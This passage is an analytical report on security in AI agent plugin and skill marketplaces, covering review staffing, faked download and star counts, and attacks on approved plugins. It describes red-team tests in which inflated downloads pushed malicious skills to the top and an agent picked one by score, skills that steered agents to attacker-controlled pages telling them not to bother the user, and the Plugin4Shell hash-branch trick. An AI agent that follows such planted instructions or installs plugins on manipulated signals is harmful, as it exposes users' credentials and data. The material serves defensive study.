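The scan has gaps for enterprise customers too. It doesn't cover MCP servers or anything an organisation installed before turning it on. It also leaves out organisations that use their own encryption keys, keep no data with Anthropic or follow the US health-privacy law HIPAA, many of which presumably have unusually sensitive data. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that the scan doesn't cover skills uploaded through the Claude API, and tells organisations to keep reviewing skills by hand even where the scan is available.

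### DeepSeek's planned marketplace

In November 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced an official plugin marketplace for Harness, its agent platform. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) describes it as a way for developers to distribute plugins and for users to find them. Harness already had about 35,000 third-party plugins by 4 November, according to *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

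DeepSeek promised to improve plugin security, but its announcement didn't include a policy for reviewing plugins or deciding which ones to list. The marketplace hasn't opened, so DeepSeek could still publish one. The rules that Phoenix describes as unpublished are for a separate programme that would reward plugin authors with free model use and publicity.

DeepSeek has good reason to decide early. Harness lets third-party plugins replace its built-in functions, and about 60% of active users have made or installed at least one. If nearly all of the 35,000 plugins appeared after the first release on 13 August, developers were adding about 420 a day. Reviewing the existing plugins at 30 minutes each would take 17,500 hours. Thirty people reviewing for six hours a day would need about 97 working days, and developers would keep adding plugins during that time.

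### How many reviewers ClawHub would need

ClawHub's growth shows how much staff time an open marketplace would have needed to review every plugin. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 on 22 June, 91 days later, a net increase of about 349 a day. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 175 hours a day, or some 30 people reviewing for six hours each. Because submissions also arrive at weekends, a marketplace whose staff work five days a week would need about 41 reviewers.

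New listings peaked well above the average in March, which accounts for 26,229 of the listings visible in June, or about 846 a day. Growth had slowed by the summer, and ClawHub had 68,096 listings on 14 July. That was a net increase of 2,921 since 22 June, but 1,601 of the earlier listings had disappeared, so reviewers would have had about 4,522 new listings to check, or 206 a day.

The table shows how the number of reviewers needed changes with workload and triage. It assumes that each review takes 30 minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing, and it rounds up to whole reviewers.

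| What people review | Listings a day | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new listing, March peak | 846 | 423 | 71 |
| Every new listing, March to June average | 349 | 175 | 30 |
| Every new listing, late June to mid-July | 206 | 103 | 18 |
| Listings flagged by any of three scanners, at the March to June average | 136 | 68 | 12 |
| Listings flagged by one more selective scanner, at the same average | 18 | 9 | 2 |

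The fourth row uses ClawHub's flag rate in June, when at least one of its scanners had flagged 39% of skills. The last row uses the hypothetical scanner from the end of the previous section, which flags about 5% of submissions when malicious ones are rare. Triage greatly reduces the work, but any malicious plugin that the scanner misses enters the catalogue without manual review.

These figures exclude updates. About 41% of the listings in June had more than one version, so fully reviewing every version would have added at least 41% to the work. Reviewers could save time by reading only the changes, as long as they also considered whether a small change gave old code a new use.

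Shorter reviews would also reduce the number of reviewers needed. In 2021 an Apple executive testified that about 500 people reviewed 100,000 app submissions a week. That is 200 each, or 12 minutes per submission in a 40-hour week. At that speed, ClawHub would have needed 12 reviewers for its average load. But 12 minutes is very little time to read a long skill, follow its links and run it.

A small approved tier limits the review work more reliably, because the operator chooses its size. On ClawHub, the top 1% of listings get 21% of downloads, and the top 10% get 47%. The top 1% is about 650 listings, which one person could review in 54 working days. Reviewing the top 10% would take ten people the same time. Even then, more than half of all downloads would be of unreviewed plugins, and the operator would have to recheck approved plugins whenever they changed. Attackers can also inflate download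 counts, but that would only bring their plugins to a reviewer's attention.

### Why rejection counts don't measure misses

Apple says that in 2024 its reviewers assessed more than 7.7 million App Store submissions and rejected over 1.9 million, and that it closed more than 146,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. Google publishes the same kind of yearly totals for Play, given earlier.

Most of Apple's app rejections are for reasons other than malware. The largest category in its transparency reports is performance, which includes crashes and incomplete submissions. A developer who submits a harmless but broken app three times before fixing it adds three rejections to the total.

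Even a count limited to malicious apps wouldn't show how many got through. Reviewers who reject 1,000 malicious plugins have missed about ten if they catch 99% of those submitted, but 1,000 if they catch half. The count also rises when attackers submit more, so a store under heavy attack can report a record number of rejections while its users become less safe.

To estimate how many malicious plugins it has missed, a marketplace has to recheck approved ones. It could give a random sample to reviewers who don't know the first decision. The sample must be large when malicious plugins are rare. If reviewers recheck 300 plugins and find none malicious, up to about 1% of approved plugins could still be malicious, at 95% confidence. At 30 minutes per plugin, the recheck would take 150 hours, less than one day's work for the 30 reviewers in the ClawHub example.

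### Malicious software that passed review

Independent research shows that reviewed stores are safer than other sources but still distribute a lot of unwanted software. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge studied app installations on 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019. Unwanted apps, which include those with aggressive advertising as well as malware, made up about 0.6% of installations from Google Play and 3.2% of those from alternative app markets. Play still accounted for about two thirds of all unwanted installations because it was so much larger.

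The comparison can't separate the effect of review from that of Google's other controls, and people who use alternative markets may look for riskier apps. But it shows why a marketplace should measure both the share of bad plugins and the number of people they reach, because a low rate in a very popular catalogue can harm more people than a high rate in an obscure one.

Browser extensions are a closer match for agent plugins, because they can often read what a person does across many websites. Hsu, Tran and Fass found in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024) that the extensions Google removed from its store as malware had been there for 380 days on average. Together they had about 280 million users, though someone who installed two of them counts twice. These figures leave out any malware that Google never detected.

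In 2013, researchers at Georgia Tech got a malicious iPhone app called Jekyll through Apple's review. The app contained harmless-looking pieces of code and a deliberate security flaw. After Apple approved it, the researchers used the flaw to rearrange the pieces into an attack that could take photos and send messages. The app also reported back when someone ran it, which suggested that Apple's reviewers had used it for only a few seconds. A longer test probably wouldn't have helped, because the malicious sequence didn't exist until the researchers triggered it.

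The same trick is easier with an agent plugin. A skill's instructions can send the agent to a web page that is harmless during review but contains malicious instructions a week later. Banning outside instructions, as Anthropic does, gives reviewers a clear reason to refuse such a skill, but they still have to distinguish it from the many legitimate skills that fetch web pages.

Human reviewers also miss problems that a person should be able to notice. In February 2024, Apple removed an app called LassPass after LastPass, the password manager it imitated, warned its customers about it. In 2021, the *Washington Post* found that nearly 2% of the 1,000 highest-earning apps in Apple's store were scams. Those apps were popular enough to make a second review practical, so a marketplace with an approved tier should keep checking its most successful plugins after approving them.

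### Delay and refusals

Honest publishers can wait a long time for review if submissions rise suddenly. Suppose ClawHub had hired enough reviewers to handle the 349 new listings a day it averaged before the March peak. At the peak's 846 a day, the queue would have grown by 497 plugins daily. After 31 days it would have held about 15,400 plugins, or 44 days of work. Anthropic promises no fixed review time for connectors that go to a human reviewer and says waits vary with the length of the queue.

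Delays in review can also harm users, because when a publisher finds a security flaw, the old version normally stays available while the repaired one waits for approval. A marketplace can review urgent fixes first, but attackers will then describe their updates as urgent. Letting a reviewer suspend the old version while checking the new one is safer, even though it interrupts service for everyone who uses the plugin.

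Publishers also complain that reviewers refuse their work arbitrarily. Some rules require judgement, such as OpenAI's ban on "misleading or copycat designs", and two reasonable reviewers may apply them differently. It helps to give publishers a specific reason and allow an appeal, especially if someone other than the original reviewer decides the appeal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a different reviewer in its submission guide.

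An appeal process may lead to few reversals. In 2022, developers appealed 18,412 app removals and Apple restored 616 apps, or about 3%. This could mean that Apple's removals were nearly always right or that it rarely corrected its mistakes. A plugin marketplace could check its own decisions by having outside reviewers judge a sample of rejected appeals.

### The operator's power over competitors

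A company that runs both an agent and its marketplace can use review to keep out competitors. OpenAI's guidelines require plugins to offer functions that its products don't already have. This rule prevents clutter, but it could put a developer at risk whenever OpenAI adds a similar feature. The guidelines also forbid plugins from selling subscriptions or other digital products, which limits how a competing software company can earn money there.

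In 2019, the *New York Times* reported that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps for parental control and limiting screen time, after building its own screen-time feature. Apple replied that several of the apps used a technology meant for company-owned phones, which gave their makers far too much access to children's devices. The security concern was genuine, but Apple also stood to gain from restricting competing apps, and outsiders had little way of telling which reason had mattered more.

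Exceptions cause a similar problem. OpenAI's guidelines bar plugins from carrying out money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers or investment trades. Yet the plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appears to allow trades, since OpenAI tells its users that disconnecting it won't cancel a trade they have already submitted. OpenAI may have sound reasons to trust a large exchange, but a smaller company can't learn from the guidelines how to qualify for the same treatment.

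Anthropic has tried to answer concerns about favouritism by charging no fee for inclusion in its connector directory, and it says everyone goes through the same review process, with no faster track for partners. But it also chooses which connectors to consider for the Verified label, which affects how easily users find them. Publishing the criteria for that choice would make its claim of equal treatment easier to check. An operator can also reduce the conflict of interest by letting users install plugins from elsewhere, as Anthropic does with connectors that people add by their web address. Developers the operator rejects can then still reach users, although far fewer people will find their plugins.

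### Keeping unreviewed plugins but labelling them

In a two-tier catalogue, the operator reviews some plugins and lists the rest with an "unreviewed" label. This avoids most of the delay, gives new developers a way to find users and leaves the choice to the person installing the plugin. How well this works depends on whether people understand the label and whether the label has any practical effect.

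*Skilldex* (Saha and Hemanth, 2026) describes a registry with only two labels. Skills published by Anthropic are "verified", and all others are "community". Neither label prevents installation. Saha and Hemanth argue that strict gatekeeping drives users away, and that systems with many ranks or star ratings lose their meaning as more plugins reach the top. They report no measurements of either effect for Skilldex. But a label with one fixed condition is harder to manipulate than one that publishers can earn with votes.

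Skilldex's "verified" label indicates only where a skill comes from. Skilldex's maintainers choose which of Anthropic's repositories to include, and a program copies in details of the skills every night. The registry doesn't store the skills' files, so users download them from GitHub. The protection therefore depends on Anthropic's control of those repositories, and anyone who broke into one could have malicious instructions labelled as verified.

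Skilldex also gives every skill a score out of 100 for following the standard format. A skill earns points for having a name, a description of at least 30 words, no more than 500 lines and files in the right folders. A skill that steals credentials could get full marks if it follows the format. Saha and Hemanth display a notice that the score doesn't measure whether a skill works well, but a high score beside an unreviewed plugin may still reassure people.

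Before someone connects a connector that Anthropic labels Community, Claude shows a warning that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth. Once it is connected, its tools have the same access as a Verified connector's. The main technical difference is that only Verified connectors can show embedded websites inside Claude. The warning therefore mainly protects people who read it and decide not to connect.

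A stricter version would give unreviewed plugins less power. The agent could run them in a sandbox, keep them away from stored passwords and ask the user before a plugin sends each message. Passing a review would lift these limits. An attacker who avoided review would gain much less from each installation, and honest publishers could still release their work without waiting for a review.

An organisation can also keep its own list of approved plugins. Anthropic lets organisations require approval before a skill enters their shared library, and everyone stays on the approved version until a reviewer accepts the next one. This is much more manageable than reviewing a public marketplace. A company that uses 40 skills could review them all in 20 hours at 30 minutes each, and its reviewer would know which files and accounts those skills could reach.

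## Ranking plugins by votes, stars and downloads

Someone searching ClawHub has tens of thousands of skills to choose from and will probably look at only the first few results. Marketplaces often order those results partly by popularity signals, which are public counts, such as upvotes, stars or downloads, that people read as a sign of quality. These counts are easy for the operator to collect and can help users find plugins that work.

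### How popularity affects search results

According to the November 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, ClawHub's search ranks skills mainly by how well their text matches the query, with extra credit for exact matches in the name. Popularity adds a small, capped bonus that grows with the logarithm of a skill's engagement. A skill that closely matches the query can therefore outrank a much more popular one that matches it loosely.

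Other lists on ClawHub depend more on popularity. The trending list ranks skills by installs over the past seven days, and users can also sort the catalogue by downloads. Staff choose 16 featured skills using install figures for the previous 30 days.

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, give a formula for a ClawHub-style ranking:

score = text match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

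If the logarithm is natural, a skill with 515 downloads, the median on ClawHub in June, gets a bonus of 0.50. A skill with 20,000 downloads gets 0.79, so the first 515 downloads add more to the bonus than the next 19,485. The logarithm stops the most popular skills from dominating every search, but it also gives the most weight to the first few hundred downloads, which are the easiest to fake.

Any bias in this score also affects agents that choose their own plugins. When a user asks OpenClaw to find a suitable skill, it searches ClawHub and gets a name, a summary and a score for each result. A language model makes the final choice, but the score doesn't show how much of it comes from the text and how much from downloads. Installing the top result adds to its download count, so an early lead can keep growing even if it began with fake downloads.

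Even if popularity were removed from the score, publishers could still influence the agent's choice, because they also write the descriptions it reads. Saha and colleagues asked four models to choose between two skills that did the same thing but had different descriptions. On average, the models chose the skill with the deliberately persuasive description in 77.6% of trials.

### Two tests with false downloads

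In late January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that anyone who used it saw a message saying they had been "harmlessly" hacked.

O'Reilly used false downloads to raise the skill's count to more than 4,000, which put the skill at the top of the marketplace's download chart. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the test. O'Reilly told The Stack, a technology news site, that the marketplace had no limit on requests and didn't check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. According to O'Reilly, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded immediately and began releasing fixes.

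The security company Silverfort ran a similar test in March. By then, ClawHub limited requests and counted at most one download of a skill per hour from each user or internet address. But Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that the developers had left open another way to reach the download counter that bypassed these checks.

Silverfort's researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. It also sent the user's account name and the computer's network name to Silverfort's server, and ClawHub did not identify it as malicious. The researchers added more than 20,000 false downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over six days, their server recorded about 3,900 runs of the skill from more than 50 cities, including some at publicly traded companies.

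The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked theirs and explained that the skill had the highest score. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw fixed it in under 24 hours.

The false downloads clearly caused the jump in ranking, but their effect on use is harder to measure. Neither O'Reilly nor Silverfort published an identical skill without false downloads, so we can't tell how many people would have found the skills anyway. Silverfort's figure also counts runs, and one person could have run the skill many times. The agent's choice is a single example, although we would expect it from how the score works.

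### What a better counter can prevent

Both tests exploited a badly protected counter, which developers can fix. ClawHub has since tightened its limit from one counted download per identity per hour, in the May edition of OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, to one per day in the November edition. An identity is a user's account if they are logged in, and otherwise their IP address.

The table shows how many identities an attacker would need under each rule, assuming each identity downloads the skill the maximum number of times the rule counts.

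| False downloads | Hourly rule, within a day | Hourly rule, over 30 days | Daily rule, within a day | Daily rule, over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 515 (June median) | 22 | 1 | 515 | 18 |
| 4,000 | 167 | 6 | 4,000 | 134 |
| 20,000 | 834 | 28 | 20,000 | 667 |

The daily rule makes a sudden jump like the one in Silverfort's test much harder. It is less effective against a patient attacker, who could give a new skill as many downloads as the median skill in a month by using 18 internet addresses, which anyone can rent cheaply.

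### Why honest votes reveal little about safety

Even if a marketplace removed every false vote, the remaining votes would be little help in judging whether a plugin is malicious. Suppose a calendar plugin schedules meetings well while secretly copying its users' passwords. The users see only the meetings, so they upvote it as often as they would a harmless plugin that worked equally well. An attacker can make such a plugin by copying a good one and adding a few lines.

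Bayes' rule shows how much a vote should change someone's estimate of the danger. If M means that a plugin is malicious, H that it is harmless, and V that a user has upvoted it, then:

P(M | V) = P(V | M) × P(M) / [P(V | M) × P(M) + P(V | H) × P(H)]

Suppose 1% of calendar plugins are malicious and 2% of users upvote any calendar plugin that works well, malicious or not. If a plugin works well and a user upvotes it, the probability that it is malicious is (0.02 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.01, which is still 1% because the 2% cancels out. A thousand more votes would be good evidence that the plugin schedules meetings well, but they wouldn't change the probability that it is malicious.

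Votes carry some evidence of safety if victims notice the harm. But if only one victim in 100 notices and withholds a vote, a malicious plugin with 1,000 users would get 19.8 upvotes on average, compared with 20 for a harmless one, which is too small a difference to detect. When attackers buy votes, a high count can even be a warning sign. If malicious plugins were three times as likely as harmless ones to have a high count, a high count would raise the probability that a plugin is malicious from 1% to about 3%.

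A large number of real users can still provide indirect evidence that a plugin is safe, because one of them may inspect the files. Suppose one user in 10,000 would discover the password theft and get the plugin removed. The chance that someone has already done so is about 5% after 515 users and 86% after 20,000. If the plugin is still listed after 20,000 users, the chance that it is malicious would fall from 1% to 0.14%. But this evidence applies only to the version those people used, and an attacker can change the plugin later, as happened on skills.sh.

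### How few people vote

Most skills on ClawHub have almost no votes. In the June data from Xiong and Zhang, 77.86% of listings had no stars and no comments, and only 1.72% had any comments. ClawHub had also stopped displaying comment text by then, so users could see that someone had commented but not whether the comment was a warning.

Stars are very easy to manipulate. More than three quarters of the skills in the catalogue have none, so a single star from one free account puts a skill ahead of them when skills are ranked by stars.

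Many of the skills without feedback could do serious damage. Xiong and Zhang searched skills' files for signs of sensitive access, such as running commands or connecting to the network. Among skills with no stars or comments, they found such signs in 42,160, or 84% of those whose files they could check. This shows that users rarely leave public feedback even where a second opinion would be useful, though the signs don't mean that the skills are dangerous.

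Download counts are higher but very uneven. The top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads, while the bottom half received 18.79%. It is also unclear how many of these downloads were made by people. A typical skill has hundreds of downloads and no stars, probably both because very few users vote and because many downloads come from programs that copy or scan the catalogue.

Xiong and Zhang also tested whether popularity in June predicted which skills would still be on ClawHub in July. Across the whole catalogue, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain. But among skills created by 20 March, those with more downloads were less likely to remain, even after the researchers adjusted for age. A trust score based on downloads could therefore work for one group of skills and fail for another. The result doesn't show that the popular older skills were malicious, because publishers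 delete skills for many reasons.

### Whether popular skills have fewer security problems

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2,500 skills with the most downloads on ClawHub in mid-March. Its language-model agents look for malicious patterns, compare each skill's description with its code, and identify skills that could be dangerous in combination.

| Result | Share of the 2,500 skills |
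|---|---|
| Approved with no findings | 9.9% |
| Approved with minor findings | 59.8% |
| Conditional: low-risk discrepancies, or a need for manual review | 30.4% |

The researchers then divided the skills into 25 groups of 100 by download rank. The conditional share stayed between about 20% and 35%, with no clear improvement towards the top. Among these skills, users could therefore learn little about a skill's security from its download rank.

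All 2,500 audited skills were popular, so the audit doesn't show that popular skills are as risky as obscure ones. The abstract's claim that over 90% of them failed "rigorous auditing" is misleading, because it includes the 59.8% that the system approved with minor findings. A conditional result doesn't mean that a skill is malicious, and it depends heavily on the model. When Guo, Chen and colleagues tried eight models on ClawHub's 20 most popular skills, the share with conditional results ranged from 5% to 45%. They used only one of those models for the full audit.

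There is also evidence that popular skills are safer. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh and found critical problems in none of them, compared with 13.4% of all ClawHub skills. They noted that this was consistent with popularity and community curation bringing better skills to the top.

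But this compares the most popular skills in one registry with all the skills in another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't scan the rest of skills.sh, so the difference could come from the registries rather than from popularity. The sample is also small, so finding no problems in 100 skills is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The researchers also treated the same 100 skills as legitimate when they estimated how often their detectors raised false alarms. The detectors flagged none of them, so the researchers reported a false-positive rate of 0% for critical problems. Any malicious skill in the top 100 that the detectors missed would have counted as a harmless skill correctly cleared.

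The scan dates from early February, months before the July attack on skills.sh. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advised users not to treat popularity as a sign of security, because they had seen many malicious skills reach significant download counts before they were removed.

### The trade in fake GitHub stars

Little is known about how often publishers buy votes on agent marketplaces, but GitHub has a well-documented trade in stars. Sellers offer them in batches of 50 or 100, and some users exchange them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looked for fake stars in GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024.

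"Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub" describes a program that found 6 million suspected fake stars by looking for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within 30 days of one another.

Fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal, so a repository with some fake stars may not have bought them. The researchers therefore counted a repository as running a campaign only if fake stars made up over 10% of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up most of the stars it received. By this standard, 18,617 repositories had run campaigns. At the peak in July 2024, these made up 16.66% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars that month.

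By January 2025, 90.42% of the campaign repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Most of the deleted ones had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. He and colleagues infer that they were mainly traps for spreading malware, though they couldn't inspect the deleted files.

Fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. That is a good reason for an honest start-up not to buy them, but it won't deter attackers who need only a few days, like those behind ClawHavoc and the skills.sh attack.

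The study also suggests that a good ranking method can limit the damage. He and colleagues checked records of GitHub's trending page and found only 78 of the campaign repositories. Those records cover just five programming languages, so the true number is probably higher, but most campaigns still seem not to have reached the page.

### Counting only logged-in users

A marketplace can make counts harder to fake by requiring a login. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, ClawHub counts installs only from people who are logged in and haven't turned off reporting, and it counts each person once per skill, however many times they install it.

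At the $2 price given earlier for an aged account, 4,000 false installs would cost $8,000. But an attacker can reuse accounts across skills, so 50 accounts, costing $100 in total, could give each of ClawHavoc's 1,184 packages 50 installs. Free accounts usually leave a system open to this kind of Sybil attack, although so much repetition would also make the accounts easier to catch.

The install count also doesn't fall when people uninstall a skill. If 500 people install a skill, discover that it is harmful and remove it, the count stays at 500. ClawHub could instead count people who still have the skill after two weeks, but it would need to collect more information about what is on their computers.

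A real install also isn't always one the user chose. Some web-hosting companies automatically put a plugin on their customers' WordPress sites, which raises its install count. Agents can cause a similar distortion when they install whatever ranks highest. A marketplace could reduce it by ranking plugins without counting installs that agents chose from search results.

### Accepting votes only from people who installed the plugin

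Requiring voters to install a plugin first would stop people from voting on something they have never tried. OpenClaw's documentation mentions only a login as a condition for starring a skill. ClawHub now calls stars "Bookmarks", a more accurate name because people often save a skill to look at later.

Requiring users to install a skill before voting on it would add only a small step to vote fraud, because an attacker's accounts can install it too. The rule would be stronger if voters also had to keep the skill installed for a few weeks, because a new listing could then have no votes during the period when bulk uploaders do most of their damage. But ClawHub would then get even fewer votes than it does now.

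The rule also doesn't change the result from Bayes' rule. Someone who has used the password-stealing calendar plugin for a month knows more about how well it schedules meetings than someone who has never installed it, but is hardly more likely to have noticed the theft.

### Weighting votes by reputation

A marketplace can give more weight to votes from users with a good record. If a new account's vote counts for a twentieth of an established user's, an attacker needs 20 new accounts to match one established user. This makes new accounts much less useful to attackers, but gives them more reason to steal or buy old ones.

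Reputation based on ordinary activity is easy to imitate. Hao He and colleagues found that accounts in coordinated groups stayed active for about as long as typical GitHub users who give stars. About 15% of all accounts in star campaigns had a fairly realistic mix of activity, including creating repositories and uploading code. Some of those may have belonged to real people whom the detection program wrongly flagged.

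Weighting votes is more useful if the marketplace changes what people vote on. It could ask experienced users to inspect a particular version and record whether they found anything harmful. Suppose an inspector would approve 20% of malicious plugins and 95% of harmless ones. An approval would lower the probability that a plugin is malicious from 1% to about 0.2%, so one inspection would provide more evidence about safety than any number of votes from satisfied users.

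The marketplace could measure inspectors' accuracy by occasionally giving them a plugin it already knows is malicious. It would probably have to pay inspectors, since so few people leave even a comment for free. User reports are also a kind of negative vote, and the same accuracy records could help moderators decide which reports to read first.

### Banning manipulation

OpenClaw forbids publishers from inflating installs, downloads or stars with automated activity, fake accounts or paid engagement. It can hide a listing, cancel the publisher's access tokens or ban the account. GitHub has a similar rule, yet He and colleagues found about a dozen sellers of stars with a simple web search. Such rules give staff clear grounds to act, but staff still need a way to detect violations.

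Detection can work well for large campaigns. In a test by him and his colleagues, their program identified 81% of the repositories promoted by the Stargazers Ghost Network, the group that advertised the $2 account. They warned that unusual patterns weren't enough to justify punishing anyone and that GitHub would normally need private evidence, such as IP addresses. A marketplace operator has that information about its own users.

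The method would be harder to use on ClawHub because skills there have so few stars. The GitHub program excluded any repository with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. On ClawHub, five stars would make a skill look unusually popular, and five friends of an honest publisher could produce the same pattern as five fake stars.

Penalties can also be used for sabotage. If a marketplace removed every skill with fake votes, an attacker could get a competitor's skill removed by buying votes for it. It is safer to quietly leave suspicious votes out of the ranking and punish the publisher only when there is evidence that the publisher arranged them.

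### Limiting the effect on agents

An operator can also reduce the harm from false counts by giving them less influence over agents. ClawHub's search can leave out skills labelled suspicious. Making this the default for agents would hide more than a third of the catalogue from them, judging by the labels in May, but an agent acting alone needs more caution than a person who can read the listing. The filter wouldn't have stopped Silverfort's test skill, which ClawHub had not identified as malicious.

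An agent should ask its user before installing a skill it has found, and show who published it, what access it needs and how long the current version has been available. O'Reilly warned that people who see permission requests constantly learn to click "Allow" without reading. Users install new skills rarely enough that they are more likely to pay attention to a request at that point.

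## Policing updates, user reports and removals after approval

A plugin's approval covers only the files that the scanner or reviewer checked. The plugin keeps its name, badge and install count when its contents change, so people may trust a new version because of a check on an old one. The first check also misses some plugins that were malicious from the start, and the marketplace then depends on someone reporting them.

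### Four ways an approved plugin can change

The simplest change after approval is a new version from the same publisher. Orca Security, a cloud-security company, tested how an unnamed, prominent skill marketplace handled such updates. The marketplace scanned each skill when it first listed it, and again only when the skill became popular enough. Orca's researchers submitted a harmless skill, waited for it to pass, and then added malicious instructions to its repository. They used fake requests to raise its install count to several thousand. Real users installed the changed skill while its listing still showed the clean scan result, although the marketplace eventually flagged it.

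A plugin's behaviour can also change when someone edits a web page it links to. In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported a test with a skill that offered to design a web page using Stitch, a Google design tool. According to Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026), the skill told agents to treat Stitch's online documentation as the "ground truth", install what they needed and not bother the user with the details. The link led to a lookalike site that AIR controlled, though the instructions themselves were reasonable for a new tool.

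AIR changed the page after the skill had passed its checks. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. A GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars had accepted it within days, according to The Hacker News (2026). AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached about 26,000 agents, from which AIR collected only the users' email addresses. Hoppe examined the file and its review on GitHub, but the 26,000 figure comes from AIR, which sells protection against such attacks.

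A link in a skill can become dangerous without the skill's author intending it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that some made-up web addresses that skill authors had used as examples now led to scams. The sites hid the redirects from some visitors, so a scanner could load a harmless page.

A third risk is that a repository or account changes hands. Some marketplaces list skills but leave the files on GitHub. If a publisher renames their GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old links, but someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository there. The marketplace's link then leads to the new owner's files. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that depended on seven repositories open to this kind of takeover.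 Of those on skills.sh, the median skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers registered the old account names themselves to keep attackers out.

AIR's September report, *Plugin4Shell*, gives much higher figures for this kind of takeover, with 925 skills affecting 134,000 agents. These are also the company's own numbers. Holzbauer and colleagues used listings from around March and tested only repositories with at least five stars, which may explain part of the gap.

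An attacker who steals a publisher's credentials can take over the account without changing its name. *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), describes a campaign that AIR reported in November. Attackers used fake versions of popular coding skills to steal developers' credentials and then infect other software projects. It had affected 487 GitHub repositories. One bad plugin can therefore give an attacker control of many publishers' projects, including ones users already trust.

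The fourth case is a copy of a good plugin that later turns malicious, as in the July attack on skills.sh described earlier. Zenity Labs found that six of the copied skills had a combined 46,600 recorded installs on 11 July, the day the attacker changed them. By 2 August the total was over 1.7 million, so about 97% of the installs came after the skills had turned malicious. This suggests the attack depended much more on attracting new users than on updating existing ones.

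### Fixing a version by its hash

A marketplace can pin a plugin by recording the hash of the approved files and telling agents to install only that version. Git, which tracks changes in a repository, gives each saved version a 40-character hash. Red Hat (2026) warns in a guide to Claude Code plugins that, without a pin, anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is then in the repository's default branch.

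Pinning protects existing users from a bad update and from a new owner who replaces the repository, but only if the agent checks that it has received the right files. In September, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that affected four coding agents that skipped this check: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

The attack exploits the way Git looks up names. A branch is a named line of development, and some hosting services allow its name to have the same format as a hash. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository can create a branch named after the approved version's hash, put malicious files in it and make it the default. When the agent tries to open the approved version, Git opens the branch instead, but the agent still reports that it has installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI did download the correct version, but a branch named FETCH_HEAD could make it open other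 files.

Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker who gained control of a plugin's repository could therefore replace the plugin without the user doing anything.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fix | Evidence |
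|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's public change log lists the new check, and AIR verified it |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | No matching entry in its change log |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | AIR says Google confirmed that it is retiring the program |

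Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a one-line check that compares the version the agent received with the pinned version and stops if they differ. But the release notes would have given Claude Code users no reason to update quickly.

AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully fix the flaw, because it is the agent that uses the pin to fetch the files. A marketplace can reduce the danger by storing approved copies itself, as ClawHub does, so that agents don't download from the publisher's repository. The agent should still check the hash, in case someone alters the stored copy.

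### Checking every update

Pinning a plugin to one version only delays unchecked updates if the marketplace moves the pin to each new version without another check. ClawHub scans every release before publishing it. A marketplace that lists GitHub repositories could get a similar result by recording the exact version it has checked and directing users to that version until it has checked the next one.

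After the skills in Zenity's case turned malicious, they gained about 75,000 recorded installs a day. If skills.sh had rescanned them daily and recognised the attack, it could have prevented most of those installs.

The check has to cover more than SKILL.md. According to Zenity, the main skill files described ordinary tasks, and the malicious command was in a separate set-up guide. Several skills directed agents to another skill that led to the guide, so a scanner that read each skill separately could have missed the connection. The attacker had also put malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July, five days before changing the skills' documents.

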